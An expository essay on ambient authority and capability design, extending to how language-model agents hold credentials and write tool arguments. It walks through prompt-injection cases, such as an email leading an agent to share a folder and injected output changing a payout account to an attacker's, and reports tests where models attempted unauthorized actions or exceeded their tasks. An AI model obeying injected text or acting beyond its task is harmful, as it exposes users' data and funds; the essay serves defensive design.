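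Attackers can also leave most of their malware out of the package. The AsyncAPI packages contained a small loader that downloaded the main program later. Someone scanning the packages could have found the code that starts another process, but not the code that steals credentials.

Per-package permissions still help when an attack needs more than one type of access. Two of the packages that ChainDrop infected, `flat-cache` and `file-entry-cache`, store cached data on disk, so they need filesystem access. Malicious versions with only that permission could have read `.npmrc` but could not have sent it over the network themselves.

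On September 23, 2026, attackers released malicious versions of a plug-in that gives OpenClaw, a language-model agent, a memory stored in the cloud. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reported that these versions installed a program that stole developers' secrets. According to *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026), the program ran when the agent started and whenever it recalled a memory, and each recall also gave the program the user's current prompt. The program contained code for spreading to other packages, but nobody had seen it do so.

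A cloud memory plug-in must read what the user writes and send data over the network, so a policy that let the real plug-in work could also have let the malicious one leak prompts. A narrower design would give the plug-in a connection to its own memory server instead of general network access. The malicious version could still have read the prompts, but it would have had no direct way to send them to the attackers' server.

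## Why designers choose ambient authority

Developers have had ways to limit a program's ambient authority for years, but few use them. Alhindi and Hallett (2024), in *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, searched the source code of nearly all the packages for four operating systems to find programs that restrict themselves. On Linux they looked mainly for seccomp, which limits the system calls a program can make, and on FreeBSD for Capsicum. On OpenBSD they looked for `pledge`, which a program uses to declare the kinds of operation it will perform, and `unveil`, which it uses to declare the paths it will access.

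| System | Packages | Restrict themselves directly | Processes restricted after a clean install |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debian | 59,893 | 406 (0.7%) | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora | 63,706 | 396 (0.6%) | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD | 7,700 | 114 (1.5%) | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD | 30,763 | 43 (0.1%) | 3 of 47 |

The package counts are rough because they include documentation-only packages, and 97 of Debian's 406 are versions of Firefox. Between 17% and 45% of packages depend on a restricted one, though often only for a minor function.

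The OpenBSD project maintains both the base system and the restrictions, and OpenBSD's last column suggests that a determined team in that position can restrict almost everything. Outside developers have less reason to do this work for one operating system.

The amount of code required doesn't explain the low numbers. For `gmid`, a small server, the restrictions took 549 lines with seccomp, 96 with `pledge` and `unveil`, and only 28 with Capsicum, the least used of the three. But these counts don't include all the work. Programs that `gmid` starts would inherit its seccomp or Capsicum restrictions, so its developer first had to split it into two processes.

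Only Capsicum makes programs rely on handles. The others limit what a program can do under its existing identity, so these figures mostly measure reluctance to restrict programs at all.

### Working out what a program needs

For *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) paid seven developers with seccomp experience about $250 each to restrict a 115-line program. The program checks every two seconds whether a port on a remote server is open, logs the result, and renames the log when it gets too big. The developers had an hour and could use any documentation.

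Six developers produced a working sandbox. They all wanted to allow only the system calls the program needed, but the number they allowed ranged from 9 to 27. Two developers allowed 15 unnecessary calls, including one that starts other programs. They had relied on `strace`, a tool that records the calls a program makes, and its output included calls needed only at startup.

The recording also left out some necessary calls. One developer's sandbox kept stopping the program when the log grew large enough to rename, because the log hadn't grown that large during the recording. Two developers blocked the call that the program uses to exit after an error.

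Seven people can't represent developers in general, as Alhindi and Hallett acknowledge. But the participants were experienced and the program was tiny, so working out what a large program needs is probably harder.

The interviewers also asked about a design closer to `cat`, in which the program opens its files and connections first and then works under tighter restrictions. One developer liked the idea but hadn't considered it, and another didn't want to restructure a program just to suit seccomp. The change would be awkward even here, because an open handle to the log would still refer to the old log after the program renamed it. The program would also need a handle to the directory, and permission to make new connections, since each check opens one.

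Several developers chose broader rules so that they wouldn't have to update them whenever the program changed. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had raised a similar concern in 2011, when Chromium's developers discussed a more flexible version of seccomp. He called permissions for individual system calls "very dubious" and predicted a maintenance nightmare.

Android required developers to list the permissions each application wanted. In 2011, researchers compared these lists with the permissions applications used. They first had to test Android to find out which permissions each operation required. They found 1,259 operations with permission checks, but the official documentation gave the requirements for only 78, and 6 of those were wrong.

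The researchers' tool flagged 36% of 900 applications for requesting permissions they didn't need. The researchers checked another 40 applications by hand and confirmed 17 of the tool's 18 warnings. Of the flagged applications that the tool could analyse fully, 94% had four or fewer extra permissions, and more than half had just one.

This over-requesting looks more like confusion than indifference. Developers requested permissions with similar names or copied wrong advice from message boards. They also misunderstood deputies. Of the applications that needlessly requested the camera permission, 81% took the picture through the phone's own camera application, which already had permission. But some over-requesting may have been deliberate, because an application lost automatic updates if a new version asked for more permissions.

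### Names and old interfaces

A path is easy to type, put in a script or save in a settings file, and it still works after the computer restarts. An ordinary file descriptor lasts only as long as some process keeps it open. A program that has to open the same log file tomorrow therefore needs either the file's name or a system that can store capabilities.

Existing programs also expect names, which is why WASI needed a library that accepts paths and why "Open" dialogs still return strings.

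These explanations seem right, but they are inferences from how systems work. Alhindi and Hallett did not ask developers to choose between names and handles in either of their studies.

### Java's Security Manager

Java once had a built-in Security Manager that could give different parts of a program different permissions. At first, it kept applets, small programs that web browsers downloaded and ran, away from the user's files and network. Java 1.2 extended this to local code, which would start without permissions until someone granted them.

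When code tried to open a file, the Security Manager checked the permissions of all the code on the call stack. An untrusted component therefore couldn't get around its limits just by asking a trusted library to open the file. But the code named the file with a string and didn't select which permission to use, so the authority was still ambient, though finer-grained.

In 2021 Java's maintainers deprecated the Security Manager, meaning that they warned developers to stop using it. Mullan (2021), in *JEP 411*, the proposal for this change, gave several reasons:

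- Developers couldn't restrict just one thing. To limit which directory an application could read, they also had to list every other permission it needed.
- An application needed the permissions of every library it called, even if its own code had no use for them. Libraries could avoid this by asking the Security Manager to consider only their own permissions, but few developers wanted to learn how to do that safely. It was easier to grant everything.
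- The checks often slowed programs too much, so Java left them off by default.
- Java no longer supported applets, and the Security Manager couldn't address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list.

JDK 24, released in 2025, permanently disabled Java's Security Manager. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley described the work of maintaining it. More than 1,000 methods in Java's libraries had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own permissions. Even finding the local time involved reading a time-zone file, so the library had to assert its own permission in case the caller wasn't allowed to read files. Few applications turned the Security Manager on, and in the maintainers' experience, most that did granted every permission to their code.

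Java 24 exits with an error if someone tries to start it with the Security Manager. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* adds that a later release will remove the Security Manager's remaining programming interface.

Mullan and Buckley gave no usage counts, but they reported that hardly anyone had discussed the warnings in Java 17. Foojay's *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security* disagreed with the decision, arguing that existing tools could find the permissions a program needed and fix the slowness. But a tool that watches a program run, like `strace`, can record only what happens during that run.

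The maintainers recommend sandboxing whole applications with containers or operating-system features such as seccomp, which they call "relatively easy to learn and use effectively", though the seccomp study suggests otherwise. These tools also usually restrict the whole process rather than the individual packages inside it.

The Security Manager's history is good evidence that detailed permission lists take a lot of work to maintain and that developers avoid them. It is weaker evidence against capabilities, because Java never required code to receive a reference to a file before using it.

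### What Midori's developers had to change

Joe Duffy, who worked on Microsoft's experimental operating system Midori, describes it as having no ambient authority anywhere. A program couldn't open a file by name unless it had an object that represented the file system or a directory. When a program started, the system read its manifest, a declaration of what it needed, and decided which objects to give it.

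Removing ambient authority meant changing the programming language as well:

- The developers banned global variables that could change. Otherwise one part of a program could store its file-system object in such a variable, and any other part could use it.
- They removed the global function for reading the time. Code that needed the time had to receive a `Clock` object.
- They severely restricted casting, which lets code treat an object as a more specific type. If someone supplied a cloud file where a program expected an ordinary file, the program might otherwise use casting to reach the cloud functions.

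This created a design question even for simple components. A stopwatch needs to know the time, so its callers could pass it a clock whenever they start or stop it. Giving it a clock when they create it is more convenient, but then anyone who receives the stopwatch can use it to measure time.

Larger components could need 15 different capabilities. Duffy recommends grouping these into a few objects, but says developers tended to build up "big bags" of capabilities. Passing such a bag around is less work than choosing what each function needs. The code still has to select a capability from the bag, so this isn't ambient authority. However, a compromised function could use any capability in the bag.

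The strict rules had benefits beyond security. Duffy credits the ban on changeable global variables with making the system much more reliable. A function without access to a clock or other outside resources also always returns the same result for the same inputs, so the system can save that result and reuse it.

Duffy's account shows that a team could build an operating system this way, and that passing capabilities took practice. It doesn't show how much longer the work took or whether ordinary developers would accept the approach. Midori had little real-world use, and Duffy says the team never had the chance to prove its security at scale. The team also did less work on how users would grant access, and Duffy doubted that most people would want to decide whether a program may use a clock.

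### What developers allow coding agents to do

Coding agents ask people to make many such decisions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 98% were more willing to allow access if it was read-only, and 81% if it had clear limits. About two-thirds were less willing to approve a request that didn't fit the task. These preferences are close to what explicit authority provides.

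In practice, 21% approved requests by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests may be reasonable. But it is consistent with the 2017 claim in Habitat Chronicles that people soon learn to answer "yes" to such questions without thinking.

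Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 53% restricted their agents' access, but 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely. The seven kinds included reading secret files, running destructive commands and connecting to the internet.

Ignorance of the risks doesn't seem to explain this. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavier users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

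Both surveys relied on self-reported behaviour from non-random samples. They show that many developers like limits but don't consistently check each request against them.

Writing the rules beforehand may not help much. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Yan compared rules that the participants wrote in advance with approval of each action by a person or by an AI model. The rules blocked less overreach than either kind of approval. For most rules, participants chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was running.

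The rights an agent will need are therefore hard to predict, as they are for ordinary programs. However, Yan tested rules about the consequences of actions, so a design that gave the agent a reference to one file or one recipient might produce different results.

### Taking access back

Designers have also rejected capabilities because they believed that nobody could control or withdraw them. Miller and colleagues quote several papers that make this claim, including an influential one on Java security by Wallach, Balfanz, Dean and Felten. Wallach and colleagues objected that two programs able to exchange references could share their capabilities without the system's involvement, and concluded that it might never be possible to trust a simple capability system. This shows that the belief influenced researchers, but not that it determined Java's design.

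Property F resolves this objection, because programs can exchange references only if something already connects them. KeyKOS used this principle to create confined programs. Miller and colleagues point out that Paul Karger described in 1988 how KeyKOS confined programs, in the same work where he said capability systems were fundamentally unable to do so.

A capability also doesn't have to give permanent access. Suppose Alice wants to let Bob use a document for a while:

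1. Alice creates two linked objects, a forwarder and a switch. Only the switch has a reference to the document.
2. She gives Bob the forwarder and keeps control of the switch.
3. When Bob sends a request to the forwarder, it passes through the switch to the document.
4. To end Bob's access, Alice tells the switch to stop. It drops its reference to the document, and Bob's forwarder no longer does anything.

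If Bob has passed the forwarder to Ted, Ted loses access too. David Redell described this method in 1974. The extra steps could slow programs down, but KeyKOS and EROS reduced the delay by storing where each chain of forwarders led.

The original belief was partly true, because Alice can't take the forwarder itself away from Bob. She also has to plan ahead, because she can't insert a switch after giving Bob a direct reference to the document. If Bob leaves the company, someone has to find the switches for everything he received from anyone, whereas with access control lists an administrator can disable his account.

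Access control lists don't always withdraw access completely either, since a Unix program can keep using any file it already has open.

Auditing is harder with capabilities. An administrator who wants to know who can read the payroll file can check its access control list. In a capability system, the administrator may have to trace references through every program and forwarder that leads to the file. Checking the list is quicker but gives an incomplete answer, because the list shows who has permission to read the file directly and omits anyone who can read it indirectly through another program.

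### What identity-based control does well

Companies usually make rules about people. For example, they want only the finance team to see salaries, and a new employee to get the right access on the first day. Miller and colleagues accept that access control lists appeal to administrators because they name people the administrators know. One central list of accounts and groups lets an administrator change the rules without knowing which programs people use.

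Identity-based control also makes it easier to hold people responsible. If each request carries the user's identity, the system can record that Alice changed a file. A capability alone may show only that somebody had the right to change it. A capability system can give Alice and Bob separate forwarders to the same file and record which one each request used, but someone has to build this and track who received which forwarder.

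Ambient authority also poses little risk when Alice trusts her programs and the material they process. She can write a ten-line script that copies files by name without deciding what each function may access. If the script works correctly, explicit authority would add work and prevent no harm. This argument is weaker for a script that imports 79 packages from strangers.

Trustworthy code isn't enough, though, as Hardy's compiler shows. Mullan and Buckley argue that most current threats to Java programs involve malicious data rather than malicious code, and give this as a reason to stop maintaining the Security Manager. For a language-model agent, malicious data can be an ordinary email that leads it to misuse Alice's account. Unless the agent has its own identity, the service's records would then show only that Alice's account made the request.

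## Audits of how agents hold and use credentials

An online service receives a request and a credential from an agent. A credential is any secret that a program presents to prove its identity or its rights, such as a password, an API key or an access token. The service has no access to what the agent has read or what its user asked for. Agents commonly get their credentials before anyone gives them a task, then use the same ones for every task.

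### From start-up to the service

Suppose Alice has an agent that handles her mail and her shared folders. A typical call works like this:

1. The agent's software starts and loads a credential for the file service from an environment variable or a settings file.
2. Alice makes a request. The model reads it, along with any messages or files it fetches for the task.
3. The model writes a tool call with the tool's name and arguments, such as a folder and a recipient. The call doesn't contain a credential.
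4. The client, which is the part of the agent's software that contacts the service, attaches the credential from step 1.
5. The service checks that the credential is valid and looks up what its holder may do. If that includes the requested operation on that folder, the service performs it.

The client attaches the same credential whatever the model writes, so no step selects an authority for the particular call. The service does receive a key, as a website does when a browser sends a cookie, but the model's text determines the request and supplies only names. If the model is treated as the subject, this is ambient authority under both definitions that capability designers use.

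Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends that tool servers running on the user's own machine take their credentials from the environment, as in step 1. Other commands that the agent runs there can often read those credentials too. Goel's *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) demonstrated this with a small agent that could edit files, run commands and make web requests. Without safeguards, the agent went beyond its task in all ten runs of a scenario with secrets in environment variables, and in nine of ten runs of another where a project file contained injected instructions. Goel built the scenarios to illustrate the risks, so these rates don't indicate how often deployed agents misbehave.

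### Two causes and one request

On Monday, Alice tells the agent to share her budget folder with Dana, an outside auditor. The audit ends on Wednesday, and Alice removes Dana's access. On Thursday, she asks the agent to summarize her new mail. One message asks the reader to share the budget folder with Dana, and the model follows it. The file service receives this request on both days:

```
POST /folders/budget/share
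Authorization: Bearer 8c1f...
{"recipient": "dana@auditors.example", "role": "reader"}
```

Alice decided to share the folder on Monday, but whoever wrote the email made that decision on Thursday. Because the two requests are identical, any rule that considers only the request must allow both or refuse both. Checking the recipient doesn't help, because Dana was the right recipient on Monday. The service could check its history and find that Alice had removed Dana, but Alice might have changed her mind and wanted to share the folder with Dana again.

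Surapani and colleagues argue that a decision about a tool call needs two graphs. One records who passed authority to whom, from Alice to the agent and on to the tool. The other records where each piece of content came from, such as Alice's typed request or a stranger's email. A service that checks a standing credential has part of the first graph and none of the second. The agent's software has handled the email and could track where the text came from, but it attaches the same credential whether the call stems from Alice's request or the email.

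### Three ways to issue the credential

How much the service can tell apart depends on who receives a credential and what it covers.

When a company gives its agent a shared service account, every employee's requests go through that account, so requests from Alice and Bob reach the service under the same identity. Goel describes developers who can't open a code repository themselves but can ask the company's agent to fetch its contents. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an employee asks for everyone's salaries and the agent, which is allowed to read the personnel database, supplies them. This arrangement closely resembles Hardy's compiler. The agent's software could check each employee's permissions first, but those checks would be as easy to get wrong as they were in the compiler.

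Many services issue **tokens delegated by the user** through OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application access to an account without giving it their password. The agent's software sends the user, Alice, to an authorization server, where she logs in and approves a list of scopes, which are short strings such as `files:read`. The server then gives the agent an access token for her account, limited to those scopes.

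The file service can now distinguish Alice's requests from Bob's and refuse to change a file if the token covers only reading. But a token's scopes usually specify a kind of operation, not a particular folder. *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a draft from a Decentralized Identity Foundation working group, describes scopes as opaque strings.

The service may also be unable to distinguish Alice from her agent. Zagidulin and Caballero give the example of someone who pastes their own token into an agent's prompt. Nobody can then revoke the agent's access without revoking the person's too.

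Token exchange, an extension to OAuth, lets an agent's software give the authorization server one token and receive another, which can have fewer scopes and can record which user the agent is acting for. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, a further exchange can add that agent to the record. Zagidulin and Caballero know of no deployment that exposes the full chain of delegation. Even a complete chain would show who was acting but not why, so two requests made for different reasons could still look the same.

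**A token for one task.** Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets software request a token using a structured description of the access it needs instead of scope strings. On Monday, the description could specify the budget folder, the action of sharing it, and Dana as the only recipient. On Thursday, it would specify reading new mail. Thursday's request to share the folder would carry a token that doesn't cover sharing, so the service could distinguish it from Monday's request and would refuse it.

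This works only under certain conditions:

- Something other than the model's latest output has to determine what the token covers. If the client requests whatever token the next call needs and the authorization server always agrees, the email obtains a sharing token on Thursday just as Alice did on Monday.
- The client has to keep each token with its task. If it saves Monday's token and attaches any saved token that fits, Thursday's request succeeds. This repeats the mistake of the compiler that tries every key on its ring.
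- The token may need a limit on how often the agent can use it. *SUDP* (2026) defines "reusable authority" as the ability to cause more than one operation. Sharing a folder with Dana twice does no extra harm, but paying a supplier twice does.

The following table shows what each arrangement achieves:

| Arrangement | What the service can tell apart | No designation without authority | No ambient authority |
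| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared service account | Only this account from other accounts | no | no |
| Token delegated by the user | Users, and with token exchange, a user from the user's agent | no | only between accounts |
| Token for one task | Tasks as well | only if the token or a similar reference is the sole way to name the resource | yes, if the client keeps each token with its task |

A client using a delegated token selects Alice's authority rather than Bob's, much as someone selects a cloud profile, but it doesn't select any narrower authority within her account. A task token usually still lacks Property A, as SPKI's certificates did, because the request names the folder separately. This matters less with a task token because the service refuses any folder the token doesn't cover, but it could matter if one task needed two folders for different purposes and a single token covered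 both.

### How the draft rates current standards

Zagidulin and Caballero's working group rated how well several authorization standards resist confused deputy attacks. Following the maxim, the group argues that identity-based delegation always involves some ambient authority.

They rated OAuth "partial". In practice, a token for a single service, combined with the web address in the request, behaves somewhat like a capability. But the token doesn't designate the resource, and its link to the resource is weaker still when several services accept it.

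AuthZEN, a standard way for software to ask a policy server whether someone may perform an action on a resource, received a "no". An extension for the Model Context Protocol adds the tool's arguments to the question, which lets the server decide more precisely, but the server still bases its answer on standing permissions. If Alice may share the budget folder with Dana, the server answers yes on both days.

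AAuth, an early draft protocol designed for agents, did better in three of its four modes, where the agent obtains a token that specifies the resource and what the agent may do there. In the fourth mode, the agent proves only its identity, and the service uses that to decide whether to allow the request. Zagidulin and Caballero point out that an agent in this mode can't signal that a request came from somebody else.

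Two signed-certificate formats, zCaps and UCANs, received a "yes". Each certificate binds a permission to a resource, and its holder can pass on a narrower version without contacting a server. Both formats did worse at identifying the person or company responsible for an agent, which the identity-based standards handle well.

These ratings come from reading specifications, not from attacking working systems. The working group agreed on the draft in November 2026, when the foundation's steering committee had not yet approved it. Its contributors include Alan Karp, who has long argued for capabilities. The reasoning about AuthZEN still seems right, because it follows from what the policy server receives. Even a "yes" doesn't mean that an agent holding several certificates will use the right one.

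### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional. Servers that support it and communicate over the web should follow the protocol's version of OAuth. The text dated July 28, 2026 includes these rules:

- The client must include its access token in every web request.
- When it asks for a token, the client must specify which server the token is for. The server must reject tokens meant for any other.
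- A server must not pass the client's token on to another service.
- Clients should request only the scopes they need, and servers should tell them which ones those are.

The rules on tokens protect Alice by preventing a server from reusing her token elsewhere. But they concern access to a server, so they don't stop Thursday's request, which goes to the right server with the right token.

For individual operations, the protocol relies on scopes. Suppose Alice's token covers `files:read` and the agent calls a tool that changes a file:

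1. The server refuses with an "insufficient scope" error that names `files:write`.
2. The client asks the authorization server for a new token that covers both the scopes it had requested before and the new one.
3. The authorization server may ask Alice to approve this. It then issues the token.
4. The client repeats the call, and the server accepts it.

The new token also covers later calls that change files, including ones that Alice didn't ask for. The protocol therefore distinguishes access to a server from permission for a kind of operation, but it doesn't define a permission for one call. A server may work out the necessary scopes from a call's arguments, so its developers could create a separate scope for each folder, though they don't have to. Even then, the client would still accumulate these scopes as it worked.

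This accumulation is deliberate. According to the protocol's text, clients would otherwise lose permissions they need for other operations. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, adds that agents' tasks can run long and need more privileges as new information comes in. That is a good reason to let an agent gain permissions during a task but not to let it keep them for the next one, and the protocol has no concept of a task ending. Tabata also notes that the July revision added no fundamentally new ideas about authorization.

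*AI Identity* (2026) makes the stronger criticism that an agent authenticated to a server implicitly gains access to every tool there. This is accurate for servers that never request additional scopes, but the protocol allows them to do so.

### Measurements of public servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 7,973 live servers on the public internet. Of these, 41% required no credential, 30% used OAuth, and 29% used a fixed token or API key. The researchers checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found one false match.

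A server that requires no credential lets anyone who finds it use the server's own authority. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one that a company had intended for internal use gave access to more than 5,000 customer records.

They also tested the login process of 119 servers that used OAuth, and each had at least one flaw. Most of these flaws could let an attacker obtain someone else's access, which is a different problem from an agent misusing access it properly holds. More relevant here, 81 of the servers connected to a further service, such as an external platform where the user has an account, and held a second token for that service. The client therefore builds a request from the model's text and sends it to the tool server, which passes it to the service where Alice's data is stored.

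*Exposed by Design* (2026) found OAuth less often, with 380 of 414 servers lacking it. In a larger pool of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools that required no credential and advertised the ability to run operating-system commands. Both studies covered internet-reachable servers, which probably include more experiments and mistakes than companies' internal systems. Their main figures cover how callers gain access, not how much a valid token allows them to do.

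### Surveys of companies

Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reported a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Respondents could give more than one answer when asked how their agents identify themselves:

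| Identity the agent acts under | Organizations |
| --- | --- |
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

A dedicated identity lets the service distinguish the agent from a person, but the agent's authority is still ambient if it uses that identity for everyone's requests. Only 23% of respondents said that an agent's access typically depends on the permissions of the person making the request. About three-quarters agreed that agents often receive more access than they need.

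When the survey asked organizations whether they could distinguish *very* clearly between the actions of people and agents, 32% said yes. 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator. The survey's best-known result, that 68% "cannot clearly distinguish" between the actions of people and agents, therefore overstates the problem somewhat.

Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported a later survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. About a quarter chose defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than chose any other option. An executive at the security company Illumio told Zorz that it is hard to say what a new agent should be allowed to do, so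 organizations plan to restrict it later and rarely do. The developers who tried to restrict a 115-line program with seccomp had much the same difficulty.

According to a report from Teleport, which sells access-control software, 67% of organizations use static credentials for AI (covered in InfoQ, 2026). The report links static credentials to a 20% increase in incident rates, but this is a correlation, and organizations that use them may differ in other ways.

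All three surveys measure what people believe about their own organizations, and at least two come from companies that sell a remedy, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The finding that shared accounts and borrowed identities are common is more credible, because it is unflattering to report and is consistent with the fact that 29% of public servers use fixed tokens or keys.

### Agents with only their user's rights

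Some security researchers would say that a delegated token already solves the problem. If an agent can do only what Alice can do, it has no extra authority for anyone to exploit. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal definition of a confused deputy that seems to support this. A user U and a deputy D meet the definition if, for some privilege:

1. U doesn't have the privilege.
2. D has it.
3. U sends D a request.
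4. D exercises the privilege as a consequence.

When U is Alice and the agent's only credential is her token, the first two conditions can't both hold. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* reaches the same result by defining U as the authenticated user who started the task.

This is correct for requests that come from Alice. She can't use the agent to read Bob's files, which is why Goel recommends delegated tokens, while noting that they take more work to manage. But Thursday's request to share the folder came from the person who wrote the email. If U is that person, all four conditions hold: U couldn't share Alice's folder, the agent could, U asked it to in the email, and the agent did.

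Whether this is a confused deputy depends partly on the definition. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term for any agent that injected content turns toward an attacker's goal, even if the agent has no more rights than its user. Under any name, the harm depends on the gap between what Alice may do and what her current request needs. The agent needed to read some messages to summarize her new mail, but her token also let it share her folders, and the email exploited that permission.

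Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how far the permissions people hold can exceed those they use. Oso, which sells authorization software for agents, worked with the security company Cyera to analyse 90 days of activity by 2.4 million users with 3.6 billion permissions. The headline figure is that workers use 4% of their permissions, but most workers did nothing in most of the applications. Oso found that those who did something used 17%, which is a fairer estimate of what an active user needs.

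Even that figure probably understates the gap. Oso counts a permission as an action on a type of resource, so a salesperson who may read 500 sales records and opens one has used 100% of that permission. The figure also covers three months of work, and a single request to an agent usually needs far fewer permissions. But a permission that nobody used for 90 days may still be needed, since some jobs come up once a year. An agent with a token for one task would have to request such a permission when the job came up, and someone would have to decide whether Alice or an email had prompted the request.

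## Audits of tool arguments written by models

An agent's credential limits what the agent can do. Within that limit, the model writes the tool arguments that determine which folder the agent shares or which account it pays.

In a conventional program, the programmer's code determines how each request names its target. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Stochastic Deputy* that developers have long relied on this but rarely say so. To change whose records such a program requests, an attacker has to change its code or steal its credential, whereas with an agent the attacker only has to put text where the model will read it.

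An account number, path or address in a tool call only designates a resource. The right to use that resource comes from the tool's own credential.

### Three checks on a tool call

Suppose a shop's agent has a tool called `update_payout_account`, which changes the account that receives the shop's income. An attacker gets the model to call it with `acct_ATTACKER_999`. The software could make three checks before it runs the call:

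| Check | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool exposure | Can this agent call `update_payout_account` at all? | passes |
| Schema validation | Does the argument have the right form, here a string? | passes |
| Per-call authorization | May this request set the account to this value? | fails, if anyone has added the check |

A stricter schema wouldn't help much. It could require the exact format of an account number, but the attacker's account number would have that format too.

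LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools* warns that letting a model control a user ID "may lead to a security risk" and recommends that the application supply it. LangChain's *InjectedToolArg* describes how the developer can mark an argument so that the framework leaves it out of the schema the model receives. This works only when the application already knows the value, as it does for a logged-in user's ID, and not for a supplier's account number that the agent has to find in an invoice.

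### What three frameworks do by default

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited whether agent software authorizes concrete argument values unless a developer adds that check. The audit covered LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. The first three are libraries for building agents, and the toolkit connects agents to the payments company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code at fixed versions, so that others can inspect the same lines, and traced what happens after the model writes a call:

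- In LangChain's older design, a parser extracts the tool's name and input from the model's output. The dispatcher looks up the name in a table of available tools and runs the matching tool on that input.
- LangGraph looks up the name in a similar table and invokes the tool. The tool code it shares with LangChain usually checks the input's form first.
- LlamaIndex checks that a tool with that name exists and calls it with the model's arguments. If there is no such tool, the model gets a "not found" result, and the framework doesn't treat the call as a security event.
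- The Stripe toolkit lets developers choose which actions to allow and use a key with limited scope. Within those limits, it forwards the model's values for the amount, currency, customer and redirect address, among others.

All of them control which tools are available to the model, but by default none checks the argument values against a policy that can block the call. Developers can add such a check or require a person's approval, so Mellafe Zuvic describes the gap as a design default and doesn't report it as a vulnerability. Stripe also runs a remote server that may make further checks, but its code isn't public.

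The defaults probably matter a good deal, because developers seldom add optional restrictions, as the low use of seccomp and Capsicum shows. But this one need not be hard to add. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists places where a developer can insert a check before each call in LangChain, CrewAI, Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. It treats LangChain's callback as able to block a call, whereas Mellafe Zuvic says the callback's return value can't reliably stop one. Both may be right, since a framework can wait for a callback to finish and then ignore the value it returns. Developers who rely on that callback should test whether a refusal stops the tool.

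The audit has little independent confirmation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same finding about three frameworks, but it cites an existing audit and doesn't re-examine the code.

Mellafe Zuvic also demonstrated the gap with real LangChain tools connected to a mock merchant system. Fixed output, standing in for a compromised model's, contained a call to change the payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain's normal dispatch made the change, and a companion demonstration with LlamaIndex gave the same result. The fixed output makes the demonstration repeatable, but it can't show how often a real model would propose the call.

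### How often models attempt unauthorized calls

Mellafe Zuvic took that evidence from a companion test of 27 models. The injected text contained a request for an unauthorized action, presented as a necessary step in the user's task. The score was the share of trials in which the model attempted the action. A sandbox prevented these attempts from having any real effect.

The 12 cheaper models, suited to high-volume work, had a mean score of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the action every time, while the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did.

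The difference between the means is large, but the source gives no paired confidence intervals, and both groups include models with high scores. Price is therefore only a rough guide to how a particular model will behave. The grouping also doesn't show which models companies use to handle payments.

The wording of the attack also had a large effect. Separate paired tests compared a crude instruction with one that presented the same action as part of the task. Gemma 3 12B never attempted the action after the crude instruction but attempted it in 57% of trials after the task-related one. For Mistral Large, the rate rose from 3% to 46%. A developer who tested only crude attacks would have thought both models nearly safe. One author wrote all the scenarios in these paired tests, and each lasted a single turn, so the exact rates may not carry over to longer tasks or newer models.

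### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic built a control called ScopeGate to supply the missing check. It runs between the model and the tools, and no language model takes part in its decisions. For each call, it goes through these steps:

1. It denies the call if the operator's policy doesn't list the tool.
2. It denies the call if a restricted argument has a value that isn't on the list for that argument.
3. For payments and refunds, it denies the call unless the amount is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
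4. Some actions need an idempotency key, an identifier that lets software recognize a repeated request. ScopeGate denies these actions if the trusted part of the application hasn't supplied a key.
5. It allows the call only if every check passes. An error during checking also leads to a denial.

In the demonstration, the policy listed one payout account, `acct_MERCHANT_001`. ScopeGate denied the proposed change at step 2, and the tool never ran.

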